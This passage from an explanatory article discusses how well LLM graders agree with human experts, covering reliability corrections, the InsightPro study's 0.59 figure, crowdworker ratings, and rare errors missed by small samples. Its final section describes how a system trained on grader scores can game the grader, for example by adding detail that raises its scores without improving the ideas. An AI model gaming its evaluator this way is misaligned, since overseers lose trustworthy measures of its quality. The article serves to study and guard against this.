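- The reliability estimate has to be reasonably accurate. An observed correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.89 if the reliability is 0.20, but an impossible 1.26 if it is 0.10.

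The correction also affects how to interpret differences between criteria. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that graders matched people better on criteria where people agreed more with each other, and concluded that the same criteria are hard for both people and graders. But random error in the human scores would produce this pattern even if the grader were equally good on every criterion.

Unreliable ratings cannot always explain a low correlation. In Tiwari (2026), *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, the average of nine raters had a reliability of 0.996, so correcting for unreliability raises the better grader's correlation only from 0.340 to 0.341. That grader gave the same score on all three attempts for 92.3% of the responses. Both graders were small, older models, so their low correlations are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a grader can be very consistent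 and still disagree with people.

### What does 0.59 mean?

The correction makes a large difference to a recent study of AI-written research ideas. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InsightPro*, had three experts score 72 ideas on six criteria without knowing which system had produced them. Across the criteria, the correlation averaged 0.57 between experts and 0.59 between GPT-6 Astra and the experts. The researchers conclude that Astra agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other, which supports using it as a grader.

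The article doesn't say whether 0.59 is Astra's average correlation with single experts or its correlation with the mean of all three. The Spearman–Brown formula gives that mean a reliability of 0.80, compared with 0.57 for one expert.

| | If 0.59 is with single experts | If 0.59 is with the experts' mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected correlation for Astra | 0.59 / √0.57 = 0.78 | 0.59 / √0.80 = 0.66 |
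| Corrected correlation for a typical expert | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Number of experts that Astra is worth | 1.2 | 0.6 |

In the first case, Astra is about as good as an expert and the researchers' conclusion holds. In the second, it is worth little more than half an expert. These figures are rough, because the correction should be made separately for each criterion. With 72 ideas, a single correlation of 0.59 has a 95% interval from about 0.42 to 0.72, so the difference between 0.57 and 0.59 is not meaningful in either case.

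Astra generated all 72 ideas in the sample, so the experts' scores can't show whether it overrates its own ideas compared with those of other models. The main results also rely on a second grader, Claude Opus 5.5, which is not among the five graders that the researchers compared with the experts.

### Errors that a sample can't reveal

A grader's agreement with people also depends on which people the researchers ask. Narayanan compared the same grader with five crowdworkers who had rated the same 1,600 summaries, and its correlation fell from 0.55 with the experts to 0.04. For coherence, the crowdworkers' average had a reliability of 0.83, slightly higher than the experts' 0.79, so they were not answering at random, and correcting for unreliability would leave the 0.04 almost unchanged. Their scores varied with the article but hardly at all with the system that had summarised it, which makes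 them useless for comparing systems, and the usual reliability statistics would not have revealed this problem.

A grader and experts can also make the same mistake. If both miss that the "etanerfigut" in the vaccine proposal doesn't exist, both will give the proposal a high score, and their measured agreement will be higher than if the grader had caught the error. Adding graders helps only to a limited extent. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the average correlation between automatic graders was between 0.49 and 0.71, depending on the dataset, so even a very large panel is worth only about one and a half to two independent graders.

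Rare errors may not appear in the sample. If one response in a hundred contains dangerous advice, a random sample of 60 has a 55% chance of containing none, though the full set of 9,000 would contain about 90. Even if one did appear, a grader that missed it could still correlate highly with the experts by agreeing with them on the other 59. A better test is to add known errors to some responses and count how many the grader finds.

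The choice of sample can also make agreement look better than it is. Chi and colleagues deliberately included responses that one of their graders had scored very high or very low for endorsement, so that the experts would see both kinds. But a wider spread of scores usually raises agreement. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a similar sample and warns that its agreement figures apply only to that sample. To learn how well a grader will do on other responses, a team should test it on a random sample.

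### Newer systems and outputs trained to score well

Strong agreement with experts for one grader and task is weak evidence that another grader or task will do as well. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found correlations between automatic graders and experts ranging from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies. Agreement can also fall when the same grader is used on an improved system. Suppose a grader's scores correlate at 0.66 with quality. If a newer system's suggestions vary half as much in quality and the grader's errors stay the same size, the correlation drops to 0.40.

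The risk is greater when developers use a grader's scores to train a chatbot or to choose between its outputs, because doing so favours whatever the grader overrates. Graders may overrate detail, for example. In *InsightPro*, Liu and colleagues had a system expand its short research ideas into detailed plans without changing the core idea. The two graders' average score for soundness rose from 3.79 to 4.08, while their score for importance fell slightly. The gain in soundness was about six times the system's lead over its closest rival. Some of the gain may reflect real improvements, since the system could look up more literature while expanding the ideas, but the researchers attribute most of it to the added detail.

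A chatbot trained on such scores could therefore learn to write longer plans without better ideas. The original comparison with experts would not reveal this, because the experts rated outputs from before the training. The team would need experts to rate new outputs, including some that the grader scored highest, along with a few old ones to check that the experts' standards haven't changed. If the grader's average rises by half a point and the experts' average doesn't, the grader is no longer a safe substitute for them.
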